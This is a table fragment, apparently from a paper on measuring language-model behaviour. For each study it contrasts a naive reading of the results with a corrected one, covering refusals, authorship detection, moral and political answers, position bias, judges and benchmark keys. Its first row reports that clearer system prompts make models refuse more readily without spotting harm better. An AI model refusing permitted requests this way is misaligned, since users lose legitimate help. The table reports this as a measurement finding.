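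| Clearer system prompts | Language models refuse more harmful requests, so they seem better at spotting harm | They refuse more readily, with almost the same sensitivity |
| Human or AI authorship | Many language models give nearly every text the same answer | Some also rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts |
| Moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 | It accepts 58% to 92% of actions, depending on the type | It leans towards action, but the estimate that it ignores consequences is unreliable |
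| Political statements, ChatGPT | It looks neutral or extreme, depending on how declined answers count | It mostly avoids the questions, and too few answers remain to establish its views |
| Risky choices, Llama 3.1 8B | It slightly favours whichever portfolio comes first | It slightly prefers the risky portfolio in the sample question, but position matters more |
| Reasoning length, two versions of Qwen3-30B | The version with 15 correct answers beats the one with 14 | The order reverses because the second version wrote more, which is hard to justify |
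| Judged answers, MT-Bench | claude-v1 is best | GPT-4 is best, as in the human votes |
| Benchmark audit | Every mismatch with the key is an error | On 874 questions, the key itself is suspect |
| Latent-space study | Two language models 14 answers apart are almost equal | They are 717 places apart without the estimated effect of the correct answer, but this depends on how the effect is specified |
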